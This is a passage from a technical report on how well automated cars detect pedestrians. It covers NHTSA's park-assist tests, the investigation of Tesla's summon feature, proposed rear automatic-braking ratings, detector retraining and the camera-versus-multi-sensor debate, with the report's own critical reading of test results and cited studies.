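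The scenarios leave out many of the people detectors are most likely to miss. The child and the adult who crosses from the left appear only by day, so a car that passes all twelve combinations could still miss a child at night. No one lies on the road, uses a wheelchair or walks in a group, and the car never turns or reverses.

Carmakers also know the tests in advance. To make the tests harder to game, NHTSA lets testers drive the car anywhere and in any way beforehand, so that software cannot recognise when a test starts. But the mannequin has a fixed specification, and a carmaker could train its detector on pictures of it. NHTSA accepts that cars may respond differently to a real pedestrian. People dress differently from the mannequin, for example, and reflective strips alone kept two production cars from braking.

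Test results can also depend on which car of a given model the testers drive. Cummings and colleagues rented three nominally identical Model B cars, and one first displayed the mannequin about 30 m later than the other two. If they had rented only one, they might have judged the model by its best or worst example. The US standard applies to every car sold, even though a test covers only the cars driven on the track.

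An assessor can learn more from a standard test by using it as a baseline and changing one condition at a time. If a car stops for the adult mannequin in the dark, the next runs might use the child mannequin, then reflective strips, then a wet road, with several repeats of each. The results won't show how often the car would miss pedestrians in traffic, and showing a collision rate below 1% even on the track would take 3,600 runs without a collision across the twelve combinations. A few runs of each variation can still reveal a large weakness, as Kidd and Spivey's did.

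Braking at speeds outside the test range needs separate evidence. FMVSS 127 requires pedestrian AEB to work up to 73 km/h, but the fastest pedestrian test is at 65 km/h. NHTSA also found that none of the systems it tested worked below 5 km/h, and that some cars that did well at high speed did not brake below 10 km/h. A pass therefore doesn't show whether a car will stop for someone while parking.

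## Checking automated parking for people near the car

Pedestrian AEB often does not work at walking pace, so a parking function has to detect people by other means, and assessors have to test that function separately.

### How parking differs from driving

Low speed is the main advantage when checking for people during automated parking. A car moving at 5 km/h can stop about a metre after detecting someone, so it doesn't need to recognise people far away. But people in car parks often stand within that metre, loading a boot or squeezing between two bumpers. The best time to detect them is before the car moves, when slow detection does no harm.

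Cars also have weaker sensing behind them than in front. The cameras with the longest range face forwards, while one wide-angle camera near the number plate and a row of ultrasonic sensors in the bumper usually cover the area behind the car. A camera 1 m above the ground captures a two-year-old, who is typically a little under 90 cm tall, from above head height, and few street images show a child from that angle.

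Small children can also be out of view in front of the car. With the windscreen camera described earlier, 1.3 m above the road, the bonnet hides everything lower than 58 cm half a metre from the bumper. A crouching toddler can fit entirely below that height, so the car needs other sensors to cover the area.

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, which returns from an object a metre away in about 6 milliseconds. It measures the distance to the object but cannot identify it. At walking pace that may be enough, because the car can stop for anything solid in its path, including a person it has detected but not recognised. Recognition still matters for people beside the path, because a child, unlike a bollard, may move into it.

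### Who can stop the car

Automated parking comes in several forms, which differ mainly in where the responsible person is.

| Function | Where the responsible person is | Who or what can stop the car |
|---|---|---|
| Park assist | In the driver's seat | The driver, with the brake; the car's own system |
| Remote parking | Outside, a few metres away, holding a phone or key | The user, by releasing a button; the car's own system |
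| Summoning | Outside, possibly far away or without a clear view | The user, by releasing a button; the car's own system |
| Valet parking, sensors in the car | Nobody supervises the manoeuvre | The car's own system; a remote operator, if there is one |
| Valet parking, sensors in the building | Nobody supervises the manoeuvre | The building's system, by radio; the car, if the link fails or its own sensors detect something |

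With park assist, the driver chooses a space and the car steers into it, usually controlling its speed as well. Remote parking does the same with the driver outside the car, which helps in a narrow garage. Summoning sends the car across a car park to its user. Tesla offers both remote parking and summoning. According to its website, as quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), Dumb Summon moves the car straight into or out of a parking spot, while Actually Smart Summon drives it to the user's phone or another chosen place. Leonard (2025), in *NHTSA opens probe into 2.6 million Tesla vehicles due to summon feature*, quotes a warning that the person holding the button would be held responsible if a summoned car ran over a child.

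The person responsible has limited control, because they have to see the danger, either directly or in a video on the phone, then release the button and wait for the signal to reach the car. At 5 km/h, the stopping distance is 2.3 m with the 1.5 s reaction time assumed earlier. Another half-second of delay in the video and the signal adds 0.7 m.

A lost signal need not be dangerous if the car stops by default. The phone can repeatedly send "button held" messages, with the car stopping when one doesn't arrive on time. This is safer than sending a message only when the user lets go, because then the car keeps moving if the connection breaks. But if the network delays every message by one second, the messages still arrive at regular intervals, so the car can't detect the delay unless it also checks when the phone sent them.

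In automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at the entrance, and it finds a space with no user involved. The Bosch and Mercedes-Benz system at Stuttgart airport, which the German authorities approved in 2022, has much of its equipment in the building. Sensors in the garage monitor the lanes, and a computer sends driving commands to the car by radio. A sensor high on a wall can detect a child whom a parked van hides from the car's own cameras. But the garage operator has to keep the sensors clean and correctly aimed, and any delay in the radio link lengthens the stopping distance. Operators can also keep pedestrians out of the valet area, which protects them even when detection fails.

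### NHTSA's tests of park assist

In *Active Park Assist Draft Test Procedure Validation*, Fogle, Arquette and Forkenbrock (2021) tried out a draft NHTSA procedure on a BMW, a Tesla and a Cadillac from the 2017 and 2018 model years, all with cameras and ultrasonic sensors. The procedure has 13 scenarios: two of plain parking, three with a pedestrian entering the space, two with another vehicle in the way, and six in which the driver intervenes. The plan was for each car to attempt each scenario five times.

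In the pedestrian scenarios, an adult mannequin started moving within a second of the car beginning to reverse. It slid into the parking space at up to 5.6 km/h and stopped there. In one scenario, the car was backing into a perpendicular bay. In the other two, it was parallel parking, and the mannequin entered near either the rear or the front of the space.

In some trials the car never found the parking space, so it did not start the manoeuvre. The table leaves those out.

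| Car | Perpendicular bay | Parallel, mannequin at the rear | Parallel, mannequin at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 BMW 540i | 5 manoeuvres, no contact | 4 manoeuvres, no contact | 5 manoeuvres, 1 contact |
| 2017 Tesla Model S 90D | 3 manoeuvres, no contact | No valid trials | No valid trials |
| 2018 Cadillac CT6 | 3 manoeuvres, no contact | 1 manoeuvre, no contact | 3 manoeuvres, 3 contacts |

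The Tesla has no parallel results because the testers put the mannequin in the wrong place.

The cars hit the mannequin only when it was at the front of a parallel space, in four of the eight manoeuvres tested there. The BMW touched only the edge of the mannequin's hand, but in two more trials the car came within 2 cm of it. Fogle and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but the software may have mainly checked the area behind the car. When a car reverses into a parallel space, its front swings sideways towards the kerb and could hit someone who is not behind the car.

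In the official scores, the BMW passed 8 of its 15 pedestrian trials, the Cadillac 4 of 15 and the Tesla none of 5, although the Tesla never touched the mannequin. A car failed if it did not find the space, or if it stopped for the mannequin but treated the manoeuvre as finished instead of aborting it. The BMW and the Tesla both did the latter in the perpendicular bay and ended up with their front halves sticking out into the lane. That could cause another collision, but neither car had missed the pedestrian. An assessor should therefore ask for the number of contacts per manoeuvre started as well as the pass rate. Across all 13 scenarios, the BMW met the criteria in 38 of 65 trials, the Tesla in 32 of 55 and the Cadillac in 25 of 65.

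The intervention tests are relevant to whether a driver can protect someone the system has missed. All three cars cancelled the manoeuvre when the driver turned the wheel. When the driver braked, the Tesla also cancelled it, but the BMW and the Cadillac only paused. The drivers held the brake down until the system timed out or the test ended, so the results don't show what happens when a driver brakes for a child and then releases the pedal. A paused car might start moving again. Pressing the accelerator stopped only the BMW. The Cadillac did not respond to the pedal, and the Tesla sped up and returned control to the driver.

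These results come from one car of each model, running software that is now years out of date (version 2018.10.4 on the Tesla). The tests used only adult mannequins, so they do not show how the cars respond to small children. They also did not include anyone standing behind the car before it began to move.

### The Actually Smart Summon investigation

The best record of remote parking in everyday use comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, which opened on 6 January 2025 and covers about 2.6 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists one complaint and at least three media reports about Actually Smart Summon, all involving cars that failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. The agency had also received 12 complaints about an older version, Smart Summon. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Driverless Parking Tech Investigated for Safety Concerns*, that version effectively became inactive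 when Tesla dropped radar and ultrasonic sensors and relied on cameras alone.

Several complainants said they had too little time to prevent the crash, even when they were watching the car directly or let go of the button. NHTSA asked Tesla how much connection delays lengthened the stopping distance, how the app's fisheye view affected users' awareness, and how long before each impact the user had released the button.

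NHTSA had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, when it closed the case on 3 April 2026. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), nearly all the crashes caused minor property damage, and no reported incident involved an injury or a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards.

Most incidents happened early in a session, such as when the car backed out close to an obstacle or a kerb. The app did not show a complete 360-degree view, so users could not always tell that the car was about to hit something. A distant user may have no other view of the car's far side.

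In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars drove across snowy car parks into unoccupied parked vehicles. The app's video showed that the camera was obstructed, but neither user stopped the car. Obstacle detection and user supervision both failed because they relied on the same blocked camera. The users could have noticed that the picture was poor, but people who have just watched a car set off by itself may assume that it can detect obstacles.

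Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Two on 15 January 2025 improved the detection of blocked cameras, and updates on 20 and 30 January helped the software miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation. An update on 6 February followed a crash into the arm of a garage gate. It added a network that estimates which parts of the surroundings are occupied, which can help the car stop for things it does not recognise. On 20 November, Tesla added object detections from a separate network. NHTSA does not describe any of the six updates as giving users a fuller view in the app.

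### What the record says about risk to people

NHTSA wrote that, out of millions of sessions, "a fraction of 1%" resulted in an incident. *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed* misreported this as "only 1%", while Engadget correctly reported less than one percent. 159 incidents would be 1% of 15,900 sessions, not millions. If there were two million sessions, the rate was about 0.008%, or one incident in 12,600.

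A more exact rate is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the number, duration and total distance of the sessions secret, arguing that competitors could use them. The number of incidents is also uncertain because it includes only those that Tesla or NHTSA heard about, and an owner who scrapes a bollard may not report it. In January 2025, NHTSA noted that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the federal order on crash reporting, but that order covers only publicly accessible roads.

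Millions of sessions without a reported injury are reassuring, but a session in an empty car park does not test whether the car stops for people. By the 3/*n* rule, two million sessions without an injury would put the true rate below 1.5 per million sessions, if no injury went unreported. If someone got in the car's way in one session in a thousand, the record would contain only 2,000 encounters, and the upper bound would be about one injury per 670 encounters. NHTSA also asked Tesla how many sessions included automatic braking to avoid a collision. If that figure had been made public, with a breakdown of what the car braked for, it would have been a better measure of pedestrian safety than the total number of sessions.

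Unlike a bollard, an adult who sees a driverless Tesla approaching will also usually step aside, so some failures to detect a person will not have led to a collision. A toddler or someone bending over a car boot may not react. The cars repeatedly hit bollards, and a short bollard is about as tall as a crouching child. The software may well recognise children better than posts, since Tesla presumably trains it on far more pictures of people, but the investigation provides no evidence either way.

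NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said that doing so did not rule out a defect. Closing it was a reasonable use of the agency's resources. However, another carmaker would be wrong to cite the outcome as evidence that remote supervision protects pedestrians, because in many of the incidents NHTSA examined, the user failed to stop the car.

### Rules for remote parking, reversing and valet parking

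UN Regulation 79, on steering, permits remote parking at up to 10 km/h. The user must hold the control throughout and stay within 6 m of the car, which must stop if the user lets go, moves out of range or loses the connection. The system must also stop the car for obstacles, including pedestrians. Staying close makes it easier for the user to hear a shout or see an adult approaching, but a user standing in front of the car still cannot see a toddler behind it.

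The United States has no equivalent standard for remote parking. The park-assist procedure that Fogle and colleagues used is a research draft. When NHTSA published the 2019 version, it said it would consult the public before using such research in a rule or rating.

The rules on reversing mostly concern what the driver can see. Since May 2018, FMVSS 111 has required all new US cars to have a rear-view image that covers an area about 3 m wide and 6 m long directly behind the car. Justia's *Tesla Model S 2023* records a recall under this standard because unstable software could stop the image from appearing. UN Regulation 158 allows other solutions, including sensors that warn the driver of an object behind the car. The European Union has required reversing detection in all new cars since July 2024. Neither rule requires the car to brake, and a rear-view image doesn't help when the car parks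 itself with nobody inside.

For valet parking, the international standard ISO 23374-1 (2023) distinguishes systems by whether the car, the building or both do the automated driving. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, also cover valet parking in designated facilities, with or without sensors in the building. When the car and the building share the driving, an assessor should find out who is responsible for each step between detecting a person and applying the brakes, because a certificate for the car alone is not evidence that the building's sensors will detect a child.

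### Rear automatic braking and backover injuries

Rear automatic braking stops a reversing car when the system detects something behind the car. Drivers use it in ordinary parking, but automated parking needs the same ability, so tests of one help in assessing the other.

Estimates of deaths caused by reversing cars vary widely. AAA's *Reverse AEB with Rear Cross Traffic Alert* (2024) cites an older NHTSA estimate of 210 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year in the United States. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026) reports that a 2026 notice from the agency gives an average of 69 deaths a year in backing crashes between 2017 and 2022, including 36 in crashes involving pedestrians. Rear cameras have become much more common, which may explain part of the gap. But the two figures do not establish that deaths fell by two thirds, because they may not cover the same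 places, and a count that leaves out private driveways will miss many of the children killed.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, cites NHTSA data in which children under five account for nearly a third of backover deaths. About four in five of those children were one or two years old, so children of that age make up roughly a quarter of all backover deaths.

Rear automatic braking clearly prevents collisions overall. In 2018 IIHS research cited by Consumer Reports, cars with a rear camera, parking sensors and rear automatic braking had 78% fewer police-reported backing crashes than cars with none of them. Adding automatic braking to a camera and sensors reduced crashes by 62%, which implies that the camera and sensors alone reduced them by about 42%. However, most backing crashes involve other vehicles. AAA notes that rear automatic braking has had only a small effect on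 injuries and deaths compared with forward emergency braking.

RCAR, an international group of insurers' research centres, publishes a test for automatic braking while parking, but a good result is not evidence that a car will stop for a person. The test's targets are a car, a round bollard and a square pillar. That choice makes sense for insurers, since RCAR attributes between 15% and 40% of claims to damage done while parking.

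AAA reversed four 2023 models, a Hyundai Tucson, a Lexus RX, a Mazda CX-30 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, towards a stationary child mannequin. The cars braked automatically in 15 of 20 runs and avoided the mannequin in 10. In the five runs where they braked but still hit it, the system must have detected something, so the fault was late detection, late braking or too little braking force. When the cars backed out beside a parked van into the path of another vehicle, they braked in 26 of 40 runs and avoided a collision in one.

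In May 2026, NHTSA proposed adding rear automatic braking for pedestrians to its new-car ratings. According to PolicyRisk's summary, cars would be tested under 20 conditions, at 4 and 8 km/h, using adult and two-year-old mannequins that are stationary in some tests and moving in others. A car would have to pass all 20, with one attempt at each. It must sound a warning before braking, stop without touching the mannequin, and have the system switched on by default at every start. After stopping, it must hold the brakes until the mannequin is out of its path or the driver deliberately overrides them.

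The last requirement is meant to keep the car from running over someone it has already knocked down, but it works only if the software can still detect a person on the ground. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to define the override as a distinct action, such as shifting out of reverse, so that a driver cannot release the brakes by accident.

Consumer Reports also asked for a test in which the mannequin moves in from the near side, with a 25% overlap. In NHTSA's research, some models avoided contact in that situation as little as 6% of the time. Consumer Reports also wants tests in the dark, which NHTSA proposed to defer. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, asks for tests in the dark and in bad weather in *USDOT should improve vehicle safety ratings by including pedestrians*. Both requests deserve support because people reverse out of unlit driveways every evening.

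Consumer Reports is less convincing when it suggests passing a car that succeeds in most of several attempts. Its fear that one chance failure could fail a good system is justified, because a car that avoids the mannequin 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 20 tests with one attempt at each. But a car gets only one attempt to avoid a real toddler. NHTSA could run each test several times, publish every result and still give its tick only to cars that never touch the mannequin. The agency extended the comment deadline to 26 August 2026 at the carmakers' request (NHTSA, 2026).

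### A short test plan

An assessor can cover the main risks with five tests. The distances below are meant for a car moving at about 5 km/h and should increase with its speed.

| Test | Set-up | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching child | Put a child mannequin about 55 cm tall 0.3, 0.5 and 1 m from each bumper and each corner, then start the function | Refuse to move towards it, or stop without contact |
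| Person behind the car | Place an adult 1 and 2 m behind the car, first upright and then bending over; once the car has stopped, lay the mannequin on the ground | Stop without contact and stay stopped |
| Person stepping in | Move adult and child mannequins into the path from each side during the manoeuvre, including where the nose swings towards the kerb | Stop without contact, and wait for a new command before moving again |
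| Covered camera | Cover each camera in turn, half and fully, with opaque tape and with misted film, before and during the manoeuvre | Refuse to start, or stop, and tell the user why |
| Delayed phone signal | Delay the connection by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 s, then cut it completely | Stop within the distance the carmaker has declared, and refuse to move if the delay is too long |

Some cars keep operating with a covered camera because other sensors monitor the same area. That can be acceptable, but the tester should repeat the first three tests with the camera still covered. In a valet system with sensors in the building, the tester should cover those sensors and delay the radio signals between the building and the car.

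Ten runs of each variation are a sensible start. If the car hits the mannequin in one run out of five on average, ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. Finding rarer failures takes many more runs, and the tester should do these with the child mannequin in the dark first.

Testers should measure the parking function's performance separately from the user's. To test the function, the tester keeps the button pressed throughout, so that only the car can prevent a collision. To test the user, the tester has ordinary owners operate the car without knowing that a mannequin will appear, and records how long they take to release the button. Engineers who expect the mannequin will react much faster than someone holding shopping in the rain.

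## Reducing misses with better training and additional sensors

If a human viewer can find the missed person in the recorded image, better training of the detector may be enough. If the viewer can't, the car needs another kind of sensor or has to drive more slowly.

### Finding missed people and retraining

A detector does not record the people it misses, so a carmaker has to search its fleet's recordings for indirect signs of them. The driver may have braked hard when the software had reported nothing. The software may have started tracking a person only 8 m from the car, although nothing hid them at 20 m. In a car with lidar, a cluster of laser echoes may have no matching camera detection. Engineers can also run a larger network on the recordings that would be too slow for use in the car, and can start from images in which a person is close and easy to identify, then work back to earlier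 images in which the detector missed them.

Tesla's cars save recordings when preset triggers indicate a rare situation, according to Merritt's summary of a company talk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar process for the company's robotaxis. Software called the Critic picks out poor driving, and other software labels the relevant recordings. Engineers then retrain the networks and test them in simulation before a safety review.

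Triggers don't flag every missed pedestrian. If the system misses a man but he steps back onto the kerb and the car drives on, nothing in the log marks the event. To estimate the share of misses that go unflagged, a carmaker can pay people to label a random sample of recordings in full. If they find 50 missed pedestrians and the triggers flagged only 30, the triggers fail to flag about 40% of misses.

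Night recordings are hard to label because labellers can't find the people in them. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to label them automatically with a thermal camera. The team mounted one next to an ordinary camera on a car's roof and drove around Helsinki and Espoo for 60 hours. One network detected people in the thermal images, and the team copied its boxes onto the matching ordinary images. They discarded images with doubtful boxes so that a second network, trained on the ordinary images, would not learn to treat a half-detected person as background.

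Training on 51,483 of these images raised a camera-only detector's recall on a separate night test from 15% to 21% and lowered its log-average miss rate from 82% to 75%. Training on 441 hand-labelled images instead raised the miss rate slightly, to 83%. Bouzoulas and colleagues compared their label-filtering settings on the test images, so the 75% is slightly optimistic, but all ten settings they tried with these labels beat the original detector. A second detector design improved by less than two points. The best version still missed almost four in five people, many of them far from the car.

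Cases that are rare in the training set have little influence on what the network learns. If only 500 of a million images show wheelchair users, for example, developers usually use those images more often than the rest during training. But if the 500 images show only ten people, the network may learn to recognize those ten people and the streets behind them rather than wheelchair users in general. The test set therefore needs images of other wheelchair users in other places.

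Simulated images don't need to be labelled by hand, because the simulator records where it places each person. In the experiments described earlier, however, detectors trained only on simulated people did badly on real ones, so simulated images can at best supplement real images. Developers can tell whether they help with a rare case only by training the network with and without them and comparing the results on real recordings of that case.

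Retraining can also make a detector miss people it used to find. Suppose the old version misses 50 people in 1,000 recorded encounters and the new version misses 40 in the same recordings, but only 15 people are missed by both. The new version has fixed 35 misses and introduced 25. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. And if ten of the 25 newly missed people are children, the carmaker shouldn't release the update even if it misses fewer people overall.

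Engineers call these new failures regressions. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, NHTSA has asked Tesla about its internal use of "regressions" as a performance metric. An assessor should likewise ask any supplier for a list of the people whom the new version misses but the old one found on the same recordings, grouped by age, posture and lighting. Some of those recordings should stay out of training permanently, or the test will gradually come to measure memorization.

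### Stopping for objects the software cannot name

A car can avoid hitting a person without recognising them as a person. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates, usually from camera images, whether each cell contains something solid. Developers can train it with lidar measurements, which show where surfaces are without anyone having to label the objects. Such a network could allow the car to stop for someone lying under a blanket, or for a wheelchair user to whom the pedestrian detector has given too low a confidence score.

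When Tesla began removing ultrasonic sensors from its cars in October 2022, it said that its occupancy network would replace their inputs, according to Electrek (2022). InsideEVs reported that Park Assist, Autopark and the Summon functions would be limited or inactive until the camera-based system performed as well as the sensors had. Tesla later added the same kind of network to Actually Smart Summon.

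Small or low objects are still hard to detect. If the cells are 20 cm cubes, a person lying on the road fills little more than one layer, and an error of one cell in the estimated road height makes the person disappear. Steam or a drifting plastic bag can also fill cells, so engineers still have to balance misses against needless stops, as they do with a pedestrian detector. The network also doesn't identify what an object is, which would help the planner predict its movement. It doesn't help when a dark coat and a dark road look identical to the camera, either.

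An assessor should check that the occupancy estimate can stop the car. In Tesla's newer end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Its occupancy output helps engineers understand the network but is not used to drive the car, according to Merritt. Waymo runs a separate onboard check that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. If that check relies on the same detections as the planner, it will approve a path through a person missing from those detections. A simple track test is to put an object that fits no usual category, such as a rolled-up carpet, in the road and see whether the car stops.

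### What each sensor measures

The other way to compensate for a poor image is to add a sensor that takes a different kind of measurement. The ratings below are for detecting a person and are based partly on the comparison in *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025).

| Sensor | What it measures | Darkness | Glare | Fog | Very close to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light and colour | Poor beyond the headlights | Poor | Poor | Good only where a lens covers the area |
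| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the car | Unaffected | Unaffected | Little affected | Hard to separate a person from a nearby car |
| Lidar | Distance and shape | Good | Mostly good | Loses range | Good with extra short-range units |
| Thermal camera | Heat | Very good | Good | Often better than a camera | Good only where a lens covers the area |
| Ultrasonic | Distance by echo | Unaffected | Unaffected | Little affected | Good from about 0.2 to 4 m, without identifying the object |

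Radar sends out radio waves and measures the delay of the echo and the change in its frequency. Fog hardly weakens these waves, but a person reflects them far less than a car does. The frequency change also depends only on movement towards or away from the radar, and someone crossing the road moves little in that direction. When the man walking at 1.5 m/s is 13.3 m ahead and 1.8 m to the side, he approaches the car's path quickly but moves towards the radar at only 0.2 m/s, so his echo looks much like that of the parked van behind him. Swinging arms and legs add small frequency changes, and *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that uses limb movements to predict what a pedestrian will do.

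A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it little, but water droplets in the air interfere by scattering some of each laser pulse. *RESOLVE* (2026) found that detection by roadside lidars was generally stable at night, but that in rain their range shrank and even high-resolution units could miss objects at close range. According to Waymo (2026), its cars carry short-range lidars to measure the distance to nearby people to within centimetres.

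Thermal cameras record heat radiation, which people give off by day and night. Glass blocks this radiation, so the camera can't sit behind the windscreen, where a wiper would keep it clean. Thick clothing or a warm background reduces the contrast between a person and their surroundings. Thermal cameras also have low resolution. The one that Bouzoulas and colleagues used has 640 pixels across a 75-degree view, so an adult 50 m away is about 14 pixels tall, compared with 51 in the ordinary camera described earlier. A lens with a narrower view makes the person larger in the image but covers less of the pavement.

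Even in good weather, a single forward camera often captures only part of a person. At low speed, the camera's mounting position can leave only the upper body in view, and on low beams without street lights it may capture only the legs, according to a Driving Vision News (2026) report on an emergency braking workshop. The report recommends pairing the camera with radar as the affordable option. It says infrared cameras would help more but may cost too much for all but expensive cars.

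### Measured gains from adding a sensor

Thermal cameras have the clearest results. In *InfraNet* (2026), a detector using only ordinary road images found 62% of the labelled objects with 72% precision, while a related network that also received thermal images found 80% with 86% precision. These figures cover vehicles as well as people, and the two networks differ in more than their inputs. For pedestrians on the LLVIP night dataset, average precision rose from about 92% to 98%. But LLVIP's labellers used the thermal images to find the people, so anyone the thermal camera missed may be missing from the count. Most such datasets show simple scenes in clear weather, according to *Descriptor* (2026), which comes from a maker of thermal sensors.

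In nighttime track tests, Teledyne FLIR's thermal prototype outperformed production cars that had radar, ordinary cameras or both, according to Electronic Design's *Thermal Imaging Helps Automakers Meet 2029 Nighttime AEB Safety Standards* (2024). The testers heated the mannequin, which is necessary for a thermal camera but may give a cleaner signal than a person in a winter coat. Teledyne FLIR concludes that thermal cameras are essential at night, but the best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests managed without one. It is easier to accept the more modest finding of Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2025) that thermal cameras could considerably improve safety on rural roads if their resolution is high enough.

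The highest published detection rate is hard to trust. *Advanced Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion System for Detecting Falling Humans* (2025) reports that a system with thermal, near-infrared and ultrasonic sensors detected 98.2% of falling dummies at night, against 21.4% for a generic camera detector. The test design allows for 80 night trials, so each dummy counts for 1.25 percentage points and a rate of 98.2% is impossible. The paper also reports an average detection range of 41.5 m, although the dummies fell 20 m ahead of the car.

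Most lidar and radar results do not separate pedestrians from other road users. *RAF* (2026) added lidar to a detector that used cameras and radar, and average precision in its tests rose from 41.5% to 66.4%. The gains from lidar were large even in bad weather. Adding a camera to lidar and radar always helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it sometimes made detection worse because the degraded images acted as noise.

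*RADE-Net* (2026) used only radar and outperformed lidar, with or without cameras added to the lidar, in almost every category of bad weather. But it detected pedestrians and bicycles poorly, partly because they return weak echoes and partly because the training data contained few of them. An assessor should therefore accept a supplier's bad-weather figures for radar only if they are specifically for detecting people.

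*FogDrive* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It trained two detectors on simulated fog, one with cameras and lidar and the other with radar as well. Radar improved accuracy at every fog density, but it helped most in moderate fog and least in dense fog. One would expect the opposite if radar were compensating for what the cameras could not see. The simulated radar covered only 43% of the objects and lacked information about echo strength, so a real radar might do better. The study trained each detector only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

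### Two sensors that each miss 1% of people

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people, and the car brakes if either detects someone. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person 1% of 1% of the time, which is 100 people in a million instead of 10,000. If they always miss the same people, the combined miss rate stays at 1%.

A shared cause can spoil the calculation without making the sensors identical. Say 2% of encounters are hard, because of thick fog or because a van hides most of the person, and each sensor misses 40% of people in them. In all other encounters, each misses 0.2%. Overall, each sensor still misses about 1%. But the share that both miss is now

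0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² = 0.32%

or 3,200 people in a million. That is 32 times the figure for independent failures, even though within each kind of encounter the sensors fail independently.

Real data show the same effect. In the nuScenes experiment by Cao and colleagues, 37% of pedestrians were missed by both detectors, compared with about 30% if their failures had been independent. Distance is an obvious shared cause, since a distant person occupies few camera pixels and returns few lidar echoes.

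Sensors that fail independently would be valuable partly because they make testing feasible. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, aims for one accident caused by a sensing error in a billion hours, and calculates that confirming this directly would mean recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. With two independent subsystems, each could fail as often as about once in 32,000 hours and the system would still meet the target. According to the paper, fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar but cause different errors, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting ones that aren't there. However, *RESOLVE* also observed lidar misses in rain, which is evidence against this claim.

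Sensors can also fail together because of their software, even when their hardware fails independently. If the training data for both networks contain no one lying down, both may miss such a person. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested several networks and concluded that developers can't assume that networks fail independently, even when they receive different data, though its experiments did not include lidar or radar. Calibration errors can also cause misses. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the position it reports for a person 30 m away shifts sideways by half a metre, and the software may fail to match that detection with the lidar's. Each sensor still appears to work normally, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out.

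The rule for combining two sensors' detections matters as much as the sensors. To avoid false braking, engineers may require both sensors to detect a person before the car brakes. If each sensor independently misses 1% of people, the car then fails to brake for 1.99% of them, almost twice as many as with one sensor. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses far fewer people but brakes for both sensors' false positives.

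*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a rule in which the radar proposes an obstacle and the camera must confirm it. At a low threshold, the system confirmed 99% of real obstacles, but in the evening only 27% of its confirmations were correct, because street lights and shiny surfaces produced misleading edges in the image. At a high threshold, it confirmed far fewer real obstacles. The rule also misses any person the radar doesn't propose.

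*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends separating sensors more strictly into two channels that can each support driving alone, instead of using one system that needs all its sensors. This requires more hardware and computing. It also lets testers measure each channel separately and, more importantly, count the people both channels missed.

### The camera-only dispute

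Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defends the company's camera-only cars by arguing that extra sensors reduce safety because they create contradictions. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Electrek (2025). Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, says in remarks quoted by New India Abroad that the cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty lies in extracting it. On this view, a carmaker gains more from having millions of cars collect rare cases than from putting more expensive hardware on each car.

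TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports Tesla's claim that camera-only Model 3 and Model Y cars did better in pedestrian emergency braking than those with radar. That may well be true, but the newer cars also had newer software, which could explain the difference. Musk was less categorical in private messages published by Electrek, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone, and that ordinary radar did more harm than good. NHTSA has since asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

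Waymo takes the opposite view, and its current system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to Waymo (2024). The company argues that different sensors fail in different conditions, so lidar still works in the dark, and radar in fog or dust, when cameras do not. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in a talk covered by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) that the safety of vision-only systems stops improving "way too early". He accepts that a driver-assistance product doesn't need to be as reliable as a driverless car. Electrek (2026) reports that he also told the audience that today's lidar prices will soon be out of date.

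Waymo has also shown videos in which lidar detected pedestrians whom the cameras had missed, according to EVMagz. In one scene that Fortune (2025) describes, a woman was about to walk around a stopped bus into the car's path. The encounters are real, but Waymo chose which ones to show. The videos also don't show what a good camera-only system would have done, because engineers who can rely on lidar have less reason to perfect the cameras.

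A reasonable answer to Musk's question about conflicting sensors is that the software should learn which sensor to trust in which conditions. *RAF* does this by estimating how reliable each sensor is, and its method made the detector less sensitive to images degraded by weather. Removing a sensor ends the disagreement, but the remaining sensor may be the one that was wrong. Removing radar also did not end false alarms at Tesla, since some of the sudden slowing that NHTSA investigated coincided with the removal. However, adding a sensor badly can increase misses, as the confirmation rule above shows.

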